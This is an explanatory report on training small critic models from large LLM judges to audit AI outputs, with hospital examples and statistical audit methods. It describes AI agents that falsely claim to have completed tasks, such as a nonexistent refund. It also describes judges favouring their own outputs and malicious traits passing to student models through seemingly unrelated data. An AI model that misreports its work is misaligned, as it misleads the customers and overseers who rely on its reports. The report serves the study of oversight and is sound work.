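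GPT-4's feedback often praised detail, citations and depth, which are typical of its own answers. In one of the examples that Liu and colleagues examined, the trained judge preferred a vivid, knowledgeable answer that was off topic. GPT-4 wrote all the bad answers in the test, so the judge may have learned to favour any detailed, polished answer rather than GPT-4's in particular. Either preference should worry an auditor, because both would favour a fluent reply with a dangerous omission.

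A broader test found similar weaknesses in other critics taught by GPT-4. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers that people had compared and rewrote them to give the worse answer some superficial appeal, such as confident wording or attractive formatting. They measured the share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong. Across 12 such biases, it was 32% for JudgeLM-7B, 39% for Auto-J-13B and 42% for Prometheus-7B, compared with 10% to 12% for four large general-purpose models. When the worse answer contained more specific details and figures, Auto-J reversed 75% of its correct verdicts, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed under 2%.

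These figures do not show that the critics learned their biases from GPT-4. Small general-purpose models not trained as judges also did poorly, at 22% for Qwen3-8B and 27% for Qwen2.5-7B, so much of the difference may come from size. A fair test would compare each critic with the model it was trained from, as Liu and colleagues did with Mistral-7B.

### Correcting the teacher with a second model

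Liu and colleagues propose a remedy for both the verdicts and the feedback. They first train an auxiliary model to score answers, using the examples on which GPT-4 and the second model agree. They keep only training pairs in which this model scores the better answer well above the worse one. The second model then lists the serious flaws in both answers and rewrites GPT-4's feedback to account for them. Finally, the judge learns from the filtered verdicts and the rewritten feedback.

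With GPT-3.5 as the second model, filtering the verdicts and rewriting the feedback together raised the score on pairs with a bad GPT-4 answer from 18.2% to 39.1%. The judge also improved on five of the six ordinary benchmarks. Rewriting the feedback alone gave 33.5%, and filtering the verdicts alone gave 27.4%, which again suggests that the judge inherited its teacher's errors mainly through the feedback.

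The judge still picked the bad GPT-4 answer about 60% of the time, and its result depended heavily on how large a difference in scores the filter required. It scored 39.1% at the chosen threshold of 5, but 27.7% at 0 and 23.9% at 10. A developer without expert labels would have little basis for choosing the threshold.

Using Qwen2.5-7B as the judge's only teacher was simpler and scored almost as well, at 36.0% compared with 37.3% for the full procedure with Qwen as the second model. The full procedure did better on most of the ordinary benchmarks, so GPT-4's labels still helped. But if the main concern is leniency towards GPT-4, a small teacher from another family seems to be a good choice.

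### When the audited model learned from the same source

Even if the hospital avoids having GPT-4 both write the replies and teach the critic, it could still have a problem if the model that writes the replies learned from GPT-4's outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied judges that favour models trained on the judge's own writing in *Preference Leakage*.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and separate copies of a small model were trained on each set of answers. The three large models then compared these students. If GPT-4o prefers its own student to Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, and Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in only 40%, that student's average win rate is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the average. The *preference leakage score* is the mean of the two judges' excesses, each calculated for the judge's own student.

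With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect is common but not universal. The score fell when the judge was less closely related to the source of the training data. It was 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 2.8% when they were older models from the same companies. But it stayed between 19% and 22% when the training answers came from an intermediate model that had learned from the judge.

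The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, although a simple text classifier identified which student had written an answer 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the leakage score for GPT and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and highest on more subjective ones. If this carries over to auditing, critics of medical advice are at greater risk of leakage than critics of proofs.

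All of these judges were large models working from instructions. Liu and colleagues found that a trained critic can learn a preference for its teacher's answers, and Li, Sun and colleagues found that a large judge can favour its students. Together, these findings suggest that a small critic would favour its teacher's other students, but neither team tested this.

An auditor can test for each relationship separately. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of a dental-hygiene chatbot, uses some judges from the same family as the chatbot's base model and others from the family that produced its training data. It also includes a judge from neither family for comparison.

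### Mistakes that models share anyway

A critic and an audited model may make the same mistakes even if neither learned from the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

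Shared errors make the audited model look better than it is. Suppose the model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge that answers the questions itself gets 800 right. Both are right on 650 questions and both are wrong on 150. If they choose the same wrong option on 60% of those 150, the judge approves 90 wrong answers along with the 650 right ones, and reports an accuracy of 74% instead of 70%.

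Kim and colleagues used the judge's own answers as the key. Goel and colleagues tested a case closer to a critic's job, in which nine judges without an answer key decided whether free-text answers from 39 other models were correct. After accounting for each model's accuracy, the judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for Llama-3.1-70B).

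This effect was generally larger for the smaller judges, which is a bad sign for small critics. However, none of the nine had been specially trained as a judge, and the comparison shows only a correlation. Such overlaps can survive careful step-by-step grading, as with the 26 proofs that four frontier models all mislabelled.

### Do large models really favour themselves?

If the teacher does not favour its own answers, the critic cannot learn that bias from it. Recent findings differ on how common the bias is.

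Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference when GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored clinical answers on four tasks. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which also used clinical questions, found self-preference in all eight of its judges. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The results may differ partly because Buckley and colleagues gave their judges detailed marking schemes, which leave less room for a general preference than ranking whole answers does.

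The bias also varies between models from the same company. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared judges with human voters and found that Claude Opus and Sonnet favoured Anthropic's systems, while Claude Haiku marked them down. GPT-5.6 Luna did not favour OpenAI's systems in that study, and in *Remembered as Brief* (2026) it was, if anything, harsher on its own family. It graded every model's answers more strictly than a Qwen judge did, and the difference was largest for GPT-6 Luna's answers.

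*K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific requests, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of three judges but much less strict with its own work. Sol also ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, second of nine, while the other two judges ranked it fourth. A small specialist model can also favor its own work. In *CLExEval* (2026), the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B gave its own clinical reasoning an average score of 0.88, while other models gave that reasoning 0.79. The gap was about half as large for GPT-4o-mini.

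A model can give its own answer a high mark without favouring its own style. If it has wrongly learned that two drugs are safe together, it will make that error in its answer and then miss it when grading. Most of these studies compare a judge with other judges or with ordinary voters, so they cannot distinguish this repeated error from favouritism. A critic trained by such a judge would inherit the error in either case. Developers therefore need to test the specific teacher on the specific task, and a good result for one model provides little evidence about the same company's next model.

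### Traits in seemingly unrelated data

Some traits pass from teacher to student through data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, known as *subliminal learning*, in *Nature* in April 2026. They instructed a model to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. After removing any visible reference to the animal, they trained a student on the sequences. The student became more likely to name that animal as its favourite. The same procedure could pass on a tendency to give harmful answers.

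van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect but found that it varied greatly. When the teacher's instructions favoured Donald Trump, a student based on Qwen2.5-7B mentioned Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student whose teacher had no such instructions. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. For some animals, Qwen even moved the wrong way and named them less often. Inspecting the data would not have helped much, since a classifier could barely tell panda-loving number sequences from ordinary ones.

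The effect depends strongly on teacher and student sharing a base model. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained students on number sequences from a teacher instructed to behave maliciously. When both models started from Qwen2.5-7B, 45.2% of the student's answers were malicious, compared with less than 0.5% when the teacher was Qwen and the student was Llama or Gemma. Sharing a base model was not enough, however, because a Llama student of a Llama teacher stayed below 1%.

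Their explanation starts from how much more probable a text r is under the trait-inducing instructions than under neutral ones:

G(r) = log P(r | trait instructions) − log P(r | neutral instructions)

When the teacher writes under the trait instructions, the average of G is never negative, and it is positive whenever those instructions change what the teacher writes. Each training example may push the student only slightly towards the trait, and some push it away, but the small pushes accumulate over hundreds of steps. A student built on a different base model responds differently to the same signal, so the pushes tend not to accumulate.

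Neither team tested critics. A large teacher and a small critic normally start from different base models, which offers some protection. But the experiments across models used different families, so they do not show whether a large Qwen model could pass traits to a small one. Even one-word verdicts might carry a trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that single-digit numbers transmitted more than three-digit ones, the opposite of what they expected.

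Liu, Dong and colleagues also tested a defence that penalises movement towards a trait during training. It reduced malicious answers in Qwen from 29.5% to 6.4% in their main experiment without making the student less accurate at its number task. Developers have to specify the trait in advance, so the method would not catch a bias that nobody suspects.

### How well do the remedies work?

The most obvious protection is to use teachers from several families, and results from Liu and colleagues support it. When they mixed GPT-4's training data with GPT-3.5's, the judge's score on pairs with a bad GPT-4 answer rose only from 18.2% to 19.4%. Mixing in Qwen's data raised it to 33.5%. A teacher from another company seems to have reduced the bias more than an older model from the same company did.

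Errors that all the teachers share limit the benefit of using several. Suppose three teachers each mislabel 10% of replies. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they all mislabel the same 6% and make the rest of their errors independently, the vote is wrong about 6.5% of the time, and adding more such teachers cannot bring that below 6%. Weaver has the same problem because it assumes that its verifiers are independent. Comparing the teachers with one another would not reveal the shared errors. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test with three judges, notes that such comparisons detect only biases that differ between judges.

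Disagreement between models can still serve as a warning. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model read an answer and measure how improbable it finds the words. If the answer has T tokens w₁ to w_T and x is the question, the score is

exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ | x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁))

A score of 2 means that the second model gave the tokens a typical probability of one half, and a score of 10 means one tenth. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, a wrong answer scored higher than a right one 73% of the time. Scoring answers by the first model's own uncertainty gave 59%, and guessing would give 50%. The second model did not have to be larger, and one pair of 7-billion-parameter models from different families reached 90%.

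Gains were smaller on arithmetic word problems, and on some factual questions the first model's own uncertainty predicted errors better. Gorbett and Jana did not test long medical replies or critics' verdicts. In a long reply, the second model might assign a lower probability to harmless phrasing than to a wrong dose. The method also fails when both models make the same patterned error, which is when such an error is most dangerous, because the second model will rate the first model's wrong answer as likely.

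Of these remedies, only expert labels can expose an error shared by every model. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and audited model against true answers. Li, Sun and colleagues found some support for this when GPT-4 judged pairs of answers that people had already compared, with one answer in each pair from a related model. GPT-4 made more errors in favour of the related model than against it, a gap of 17.8 points. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points, but changing its instructions or paraphrasing the answers did not help.

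How a developer uses the expert labels affects which errors the critic inherits. In the hospital example, 500 of the 5,000 replies left out emergency advice, and the teacher wrongly passed them all. If physicians relabel a random 200 of the 5,000, they will correct about 20 of these errors. The critic then trains on about 20 flags and 480 passes for this type of reply, learns a flag probability of about 0.04, and still passes them all. But 20 similar corrections are enough for the engineers to notice the pattern. They can add a requirement for emergency advice to the teacher's instructions and have the teacher relabel the whole set.

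The critic and teacher both pass these replies, so the physicians will find the pattern only if they review some of the replies that every model approved.

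## Why do rare failures get past a critic?

A critic can easily miss a dangerous kind of reply that turns up once in a thousand, even if its teacher has no blind spots, because its training data contain too few examples to learn from. If it does learn to recognise these replies, its false alarms will still far outnumber the real failures, and the people who read its flags may stop taking them seriously.

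### Too few examples

Suppose the hospital's engineers collect 10,000 replies for the teacher to label. If one reply in 1,000 is unsafe, the set holds about 10 unsafe replies. Suppose also that failures come in 20 equally common kinds, such as a child's dose calculated for an adult or an overlooked drug interaction. Each kind then appears 0.5 times on average, and the chance that a given kind never appears is

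e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61

The critic will therefore get no examples of about 12 of the 20 kinds. The engineers would need about 60,000 replies for a 95% chance of including at least one example of a given kind.

A teacher that misses a fifth of unsafe replies would label about two of the ten as safe. If one of those two is the only training example of its kind, the critic is trained to pass replies of that kind.

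The usual measures of training progress barely change when a critic misses rare failures. A critic that flags nothing agrees 99.9% of the time with a teacher that flags one reply in 1,000. Cross-entropy loss has the same weakness. A critic that gives every reply a flag probability of 0.1% has an average loss of about 0.008, so learning to recognise every failure could lower the loss by only that much. If half the replies were unsafe, a critic that gave every reply a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and learning to recognise the failures could lower the loss far more.

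General knowledge helps the small model somewhat, since the model may recognise a dangerous dose even if it saw none in fine-tuning. The critic from Aali and colleagues caught 64% of unsafe texts before any fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on thousands of replies labelled "sound" could make a model less likely to flag anything.

### Too many false alarms

After training, the same critic caught 75.2% of unsafe texts and flagged 16.1% of safe ones. Suppose it had the same rates on 100,000 answers, of which 100 were unsafe.

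| | Critic flags | Critic passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Safe | 16,084 | 83,816 | 99,900 |

Only one flag in about 215 is real. A physician who spent two minutes on each flag would work for about 540 hours to find 75 unsafe answers. (The figures as printed, with their labels apparently swapped, would give 84 caught, 16 missed and about 24,800 false alarms, or one real flag in about 300.)

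In general, if p is the prevalence, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

When failures are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate f helps far more than raising s, the share of failures caught. Even if the critic caught all 100 unsafe answers, only one flag in 162 would be real, which is hardly an improvement. For half the flags to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.08%, roughly one two-hundredth of the measured rate.

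The measured rates may also be wrong for ordinary use, because tests of critics usually contain far more flawed outputs than real life does. In Aali and colleagues' test, 44% of the outputs were flawed. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) examines benchmarks in which each case has two notes that differ by one sentence, one with a planted error and one without, so half the notes are flawed. Both the flawed and the sound outputs in such tests can also differ from ordinary ones. The "safe" texts in Aali and colleagues' test included some with low-risk errors, which the critic may be more likely to flag than clean text, so its false-alarm rate in a hospital might be lower than 16%.

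The rate can also rise sharply. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of finding omissions in clinical notes that AI systems write from recorded consultations. One method lists the facts in the transcript and checks each against the note, and the other uses a single prompt for the whole task. They tested both on notes made by deleting one fact from a complete note, and then on 261 notes from commercial products.

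| | Omissions caught, test notes | False alarms, test notes | Omissions caught, real notes | False alarms, real notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-by-fact check | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both methods flagged many more of the real notes, including notes that a verification panel had cleared. The team had repaired its own clean notes until they recorded nearly every important fact, but acceptable real notes leave many facts out. With its cut-off reset on the real notes, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. These judges were large models, but a small critic's cut-off would need resetting for the same reason, which requires real outputs with trustworthy labels.

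A model trained against a critic can also drift towards the flawed outputs that the critic wrongly accepts, and the critic's average accuracy beforehand does not predict this, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies, and Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*

### Agents that claim success after failing

A small detector can beat large judges at finding a particular failure if it has the right labels. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied AI agents that say they have finished a task when they have not. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer that a $686 refund is on its way when the database has no record of it. Of 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, 616 ended in such a false success.

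Advani trained a detector on the frequencies of words and word pairs in the conversations. When each could flag only 5% of conversations, the detector found 51% of the false successes and the best language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 6%.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because the test sets contained different shares of false successes. The published recall and precision imply that false successes made up about 7% of the conversations in the detector's test set and about 47% in the judge's. At 47%, a judge that flagged 5% of conversations could find at most about 11% of the false successes. Reweighting the judge's results to a 7% share suggests that it would still have found only about 7% of them. The gap therefore appears to be real, but this estimate rests on about ten flagged conversations.

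A fairer measure is the chance that a method ranks a random false success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, because it does not depend on how common false successes are. Guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, and the judge scored 0.64. The judges apparently took confident closing messages as evidence that the agent had done its job. Giving them the full task specification did not help.

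The detector had better labels than most critics could get. For every conversation, a program compared the final state of the database with what the task required. Among the failures, text patterns then separated false claims of success from honest admissions of failure. Human checks agreed with 91.5% of these labels in a sample of 200. The hospital has no database recording whether its advice was safe. If Advani had trained the detector on the judges' verdicts instead, it would presumably have learned their tendency to accept confident endings. The study is therefore good evidence for training small critics on outcomes where these are known, but not for training them to imitate other judges' verdicts.

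The detector also depended on the vocabulary of its subject. When it moved between airline and retail conversations, its score fell from 0.83 to about 0.67. A simpler version recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83 with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new subject. False successes were common enough to supply those examples, but at a rate of one failure in 1,000, all 9,876 conversations would have contained only about ten.

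### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

When real failures are scarce, developers can make more by damaging sound outputs, as Aali and colleagues did. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) found that OpenAI's CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did. But *Mycelium* (2026), a study of methods for detecting fabricated claims, warns that performance on synthetic errors does not necessarily carry over to errors that models make unprompted.

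*HalluPeer* (2026) tested this with reviews of scientific papers. A language model inserted false statements about the papers into real reviews, and small models learned to find them. Two experts separately read 1,161 unaltered reviews and found 20 real errors. In one review of this kind, the reviewer asked why the threshold was 0.5 when the paper gave it as 0.2. The table compares the models on the 1,161 reviews.

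| | Real errors found (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 14 | 388 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | 16 | 264 |
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 19 | 337 |
| Qwen3-32B, after training | 20 | 252 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with instructions only | 17 | 3 |

Training on planted errors helped both models find real ones and reduced their false alarms. But the test on planted errors greatly overstated how well the trained 7-billion-parameter model worked. In that test, 89% of its flags were correct, and its precision and recall imply a false-alarm rate of about 11%. On the unaltered reviews, only about one flag in 18 was correct, and the false-alarm rate was 23%. Precision fell mostly because real errors are rare, but their rarity doesn't explain why the false-alarm rate doubled. Some false alarms occurred when reviewers quoted exaggerated claims from the papers,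 and training on inserted false statements doesn't teach a critic to tell such quotations from reviewers' own false statements.

Testing on planted errors could also have led a developer to choose the wrong critic. In that test, the trained small models beat every model that worked from instructions alone, including GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.7 was not included, but on the unaltered reviews the better small critic raised about 80 times as many false alarms as Opus did. With only 20 real errors, the differences in how many each model found could easily be due to chance.

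Planted errors can also have the wrong mix of types. Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in AI-written clinical notes, but in Aali and colleagues' test, fabrications outnumbered omissions. Omissions are hard to plant convincingly. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. A developer who keeps only the errors that are easy to plant will train a critic on an unrepresentative set.

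Training a critic on planted errors may not be enough, even when they closely match real ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the planted arithmetic errors covered nearly all the mistakes a model made by itself, yet training on them did not teach the model to correct itself. Correcting one's own work differs from judging someone else's, so this is only indirect evidence about critics.

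A compromise is to make natural errors more frequent. The hospital could give its model unusually long or incomplete patient records and collect the mistakes it makes. *Mycelium* calls such errors "semi-natural", because the model produces them itself under conditions that someone chose. The mix of errors would still differ from that in ordinary use, and somebody would have to find and label them.

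### Balancing the training data

Another remedy is to repeat the rare failures until they make up, say, half of the training set, so that a critic that passes everything has a high loss. Repeating examples with rarer scores helped Buckley and colleagues' critic on one task, but they were balancing low scores against high ones, not trying to detect failures as rare as one in 1,000.

Repeating examples adds no new information. If the engineers have ten unsafe replies and repeat each one 999 times, the critic may memorise those ten replies, and it will still have no examples of the 12 missing kinds of failure. Balancing is more useful when the set is so large that even a small share of failures includes hundreds of different ones to repeat.

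Training a critic on a higher share of failures than it will see in use inflates its probabilities. Suppose half the training replies are unsafe but only one in 1,000 is unsafe in use. By Bayes' rule, the engineers have to divide the critic's odds by 999 to correct for this. A flag probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in training, but 9 to 999 in use, which is a probability of about 0.9%. A reply is more likely unsafe than safe only if the critic gives it a probability above 0.999. The engineers can easily move the cut-off there, but with so few real failures to test on, it is hard to check whether scores that high are accurate.

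### Searching for failures and calling in experts

Engineers can look for more failures instead of copying the few they have. *HalluPeer* ran its trained detector on 13,803 reviews, and experts examined 200 of the flagged passages and confirmed 11 errors (5.5%). In the smaller set that experts had read in full, 1.7% of reviews contained an error, so the search was perhaps three times as productive as reading at random. The comparison is rough because the first rate is per flagged passage and the second is per review.

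A critic can only find failures that it already partly recognises, so using it to search for more will mostly add examples of familiar types. A hospital could also search by subject, for example by having physicians read every reply to a patient who mentions chest pain, whatever score the critic gave it. This would find failures that the critic confidently passes, but only in subjects somebody has thought to check.

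Sending the critic's uncertain cases to experts has the same weakness. It works if the critic is uncertain in the cases it gets wrong. But if a kind of failure was absent from the critic's training data, the critic may give it the same low flag probability as an ordinary sound reply, so the expert will never see it. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested statistical monitors that need little compute and learn what an agent's healthy runs look like. They caught many deliberately introduced failures, but ranked 11 natural ones no better than chance. An expert who read the runs these monitors ranked as most suspicious would have done no better than one who picked runs at random. Eleven failures are too few for a firm conclusion, but they are a reason to test any such scheme on natural failures.

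The result also depends on how accurate the judge of the referred cases is. Dubey simulated a scheme in which a monitor referred suspicious runs to a large judge, which was assumed to catch 90% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 2%. The scheme kept 82% of the detections that the judge would have made by reading every run, with 8% as many calls to the judge. A real judge caught 55% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5%. With those rates in the simulation, the share of detections kept fell to 43%.

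Referral works better for removing false alarms. In the *HalluPeer* test, the 32-billion-parameter critic flagged 272 reviews, including all 20 with real errors. If Claude Opus 4.7 had read only those 272, it would have found the same 17 errors as before, with at most three false alarms and 77% fewer reviews to read. If the 7-billion-parameter critic had read first, four of the real errors would never have reached Claude. The hospital could set the first critic's cut-off low, accept thousands of false alarms, and have a stronger model remove most of them before a physician sees any.

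### Separate checks for named hazards

A critic that gives one overall verdict can miss a serious flaw in an output that is mostly fine. The fact-by-fact method from Fox and colleagues produces about 38 verdicts per note. When they averaged the verdicts, clean notes scored 0.953 and notes with an omission scored 0.929, too small a difference to be much use. Flagging notes with a low average caught 7.6% of those with an omission, at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Using the same verdicts to flag any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

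Different hazards may need different critics. The fact-by-fact method ranked a note with an omission below its intact version up to 79% of the time. For notes with added or altered content, the figure was only 62% to 66%, because inventing a fact does not remove any real ones. The best ordinary judge reached 94% on added or altered content but only 63% on omissions.

Some hazards can be defined precisely enough to check with a fixed rule. Dubey wrote checks that recompute a total from the data an agent received and confirm that the agent took every required step. Together they caught 96% of failures, with no false alarms on 63 sound runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% with 11 false alarms. On 120 new runs, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. Another check, on whether each tool returned data in a valid form, flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs.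 It caught fewer than half of the corrupted results planted to test it, but when failures are rare, it is worth missing many of them to keep false alarms low.

Rules and language models can also catch errors that the other misses. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a rule-based checker caught 71% of planted errors in the work of clinical agents, a majority vote of language-model judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. The checker also found failures that had not been planted, in 9 of 587 unaltered runs that the benchmark's own grader had accepted. In all nine, the agent had rightly ordered nothing but had never looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision.

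No rule can decide whether a patient with a tight chest can wait until Monday, so the hospital would need a trained critic for that hazard. Even if a narrow critic is no more accurate than a general one, more of its flags can be real if unsafe answers are more common among those it reads. Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 answers concern chest symptoms, and that these include 20 of the 100 unsafe answers. Then 1% of the chest answers are unsafe, compared with 0.1% of all answers. With the same detection and false-alarm rates as before, a critic that reads only the chest answers catches 15 of the 20 unsafe ones and raises about 319 false alarms. About one flag in 22 is real, compared with one in 215 when the critic reads all the answers. The engineers can also collect examples of one hazard far more easily than examples of every possible hazard.

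The hospital cannot add such checks indefinitely, because their false alarms accumulate. If twenty independent checks ran on every reply and each wrongly flagged 1% of sound replies, together they would flag about 18% of sound replies, slightly more than the single general critic did. The checks would also cover only hazards that someone had thought of.

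## How many expert judgements does an audit still need?

To show that a system's failure rate is acceptable, an auditor needs a few hundred expert judgements if the limit is around 25%, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%. A good critic can cut that number by about two-thirds when the limit is 25%. At 0.1%, however, correcting for the critic's mistakes can take hundreds of times more expert judgements than checking the system without a critic.

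### From flag rate to failure rate

Suppose the hospital's critic flags 20% of replies. The share of unsafe replies could be much lower, because some flags are false alarms, or higher, because the critic misses some unsafe replies. If s is the critic's sensitivity, f its false-alarm rate and p the true failure rate, then on average

flag rate = f + (s − f)p

The critic from Aali and colleagues has a sensitivity of 75.2% and a false-alarm rate of 16.1%, so it would flag 16.1% of replies from a system that never failed and 19.1% from a system that failed 5% of the time. Its flag rate would match the failure rate only if about 39% of replies were unsafe, where its misses and false alarms happen to be equal in number.

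Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the failure rate:

p = (flag rate − f) / (s − f)

After correction, a flag rate of 20% becomes (0.20 − 0.161) / 0.591, or 6.6%. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and notes that most evaluations report the judge's raw rate without a confidence interval.

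The correction magnifies any mistake in the critic's estimated error rates, because it divides by s − f. If the hospital estimated the false-alarm rate at 17.1% instead of 16.1%, the estimated failure rate would drop from 6.6% to 5.0%. If the critic flagged only 15% of replies, the formula would give −1.9% with the original 16.1% false-alarm rate. A negative failure rate is impossible, so either the flag rate was low by chance or the false-alarm rate is wrong.

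### Testing a system against a limit

A certifier may need only good evidence that a system's failure rate is below some limit α. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a critic-based test for this. The test assumes that the failure rate is at least α and certifies the system only if the data would be unlikely under that assumption. A system with a failure rate of exactly α should pass about 5% of the time.

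Suppose the limit is 25%. Physicians label a random sample of 400 replies, the calibration set, and find 80 flawed and 320 sound. The critic reads the same replies and flags 76 of the flawed ones and 16 of the sound ones, so its estimated sensitivity is 95% and its estimated false-alarm rate is 5%. If the system failed exactly 25% of the time, the critic would be expected to flag

α′ = f + (s − f)α = 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 27.5%

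The critic then labels a much larger set, say 10,000 new replies. A flag rate just under 27.5% would not be enough to certify the system, since it could be due to chance or to errors in the estimates of s and f. The test therefore uses a lower threshold:

c = α′ − 1.645 √[α′(1 − α′)/N + α²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/n₀]

Here N is the number of replies that only the critic labels, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of flawed and sound replies in the calibration set. The three terms under the root account for chance variation in the large set, uncertainty about the sensitivity and uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. With the factor 1.645, a system at the limit has a 5% risk of being wrongly certified.

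In the example, c is 25.5%. The critic's flag rate will usually be below c if the true failure rate is below about 22.8%. With the 400 expert labels alone, the hospital could certify the system only if the physicians judged fewer than 21.4% of the replies flawed. The critic therefore makes it easier for a sound system to pass, without raising the risk of certifying a bad one.

More critic labels shrink only the first term under the root, because the other two depend on the expert labels. Feng and colleagues call the resulting loss, compared with a test that uses the critic's exact error rates, the "oracle gap". They tried their test on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot answers. It did better than expert labels alone when the critic was reliable and worse when the critic was weak, and it never matched the version with exact error rates.

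One way to narrow the gap is to restrict the estimates to a plausible range, such as a false-alarm rate below 20%. But if the assumed range is wrong, the test can certify bad systems more than 5% of the time.

### When does the critic save labels?

With unlimited critic labels and a large calibration set, Feng and colleagues' test has a better chance of passing a good system than expert labels alone if

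(s − f)² > [α²s(1 − s)/p + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)]

Suppose the limit is 25% and the system's true failure rate is 20%. For the critic from Aali and colleagues, the left side is 0.35 and the right side is 0.96, so the hospital would do better without it. For the critic in the example above, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the two sides are 0.81 and 0.30. The table gives the number of expert labels needed for an 80% chance of passing.

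| Method | Expert labels needed |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 440 |
| Corrected test, critic from Aali and colleagues | 1,085 |
| Corrected test, critic with 95% sensitivity and 5% false alarms | 147 |

Few real critics seem good enough to reduce the number of expert labels an audit needs. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairs of judge and audited model. They calculated how many expert labels an auditor would need to estimate each model's accuracy with the correction formula. Only six pairs needed fewer labels than checking a random sample directly on the text questions, and none did on questions with images. These figures are optimistic because they assume unlimited critic labels and a calibration set with the ideal mix of right and wrong answers.

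The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, needed about 31% fewer labels than direct checking. Claude Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5 needed four times as many as direct checking, although 84% of its verdicts were correct. A judge that accepted every answer would have been correct about 81% of the time, because GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly.

### Showing that failures are rare

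For a dangerous kind of reply, a hospital might want to show that the failure rate is below 0.1%. It can do this without a critic by having physicians read a random sample of replies. If the system failed in exactly 0.1% of replies, the chance of no failures in a sample of n would be 0.999ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 2,995. If physicians read 2,995 replies and find no failure, they have shown with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. At two minutes per reply, the reading takes about 100 hours.

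A good system can still fail this check by bad luck. One that fails once in 10,000 replies would pass 74% of the time, and one that fails once in 2,000 would pass only 22% of the time. The hospital could allow one failure, but would then have to check 4,742 replies.

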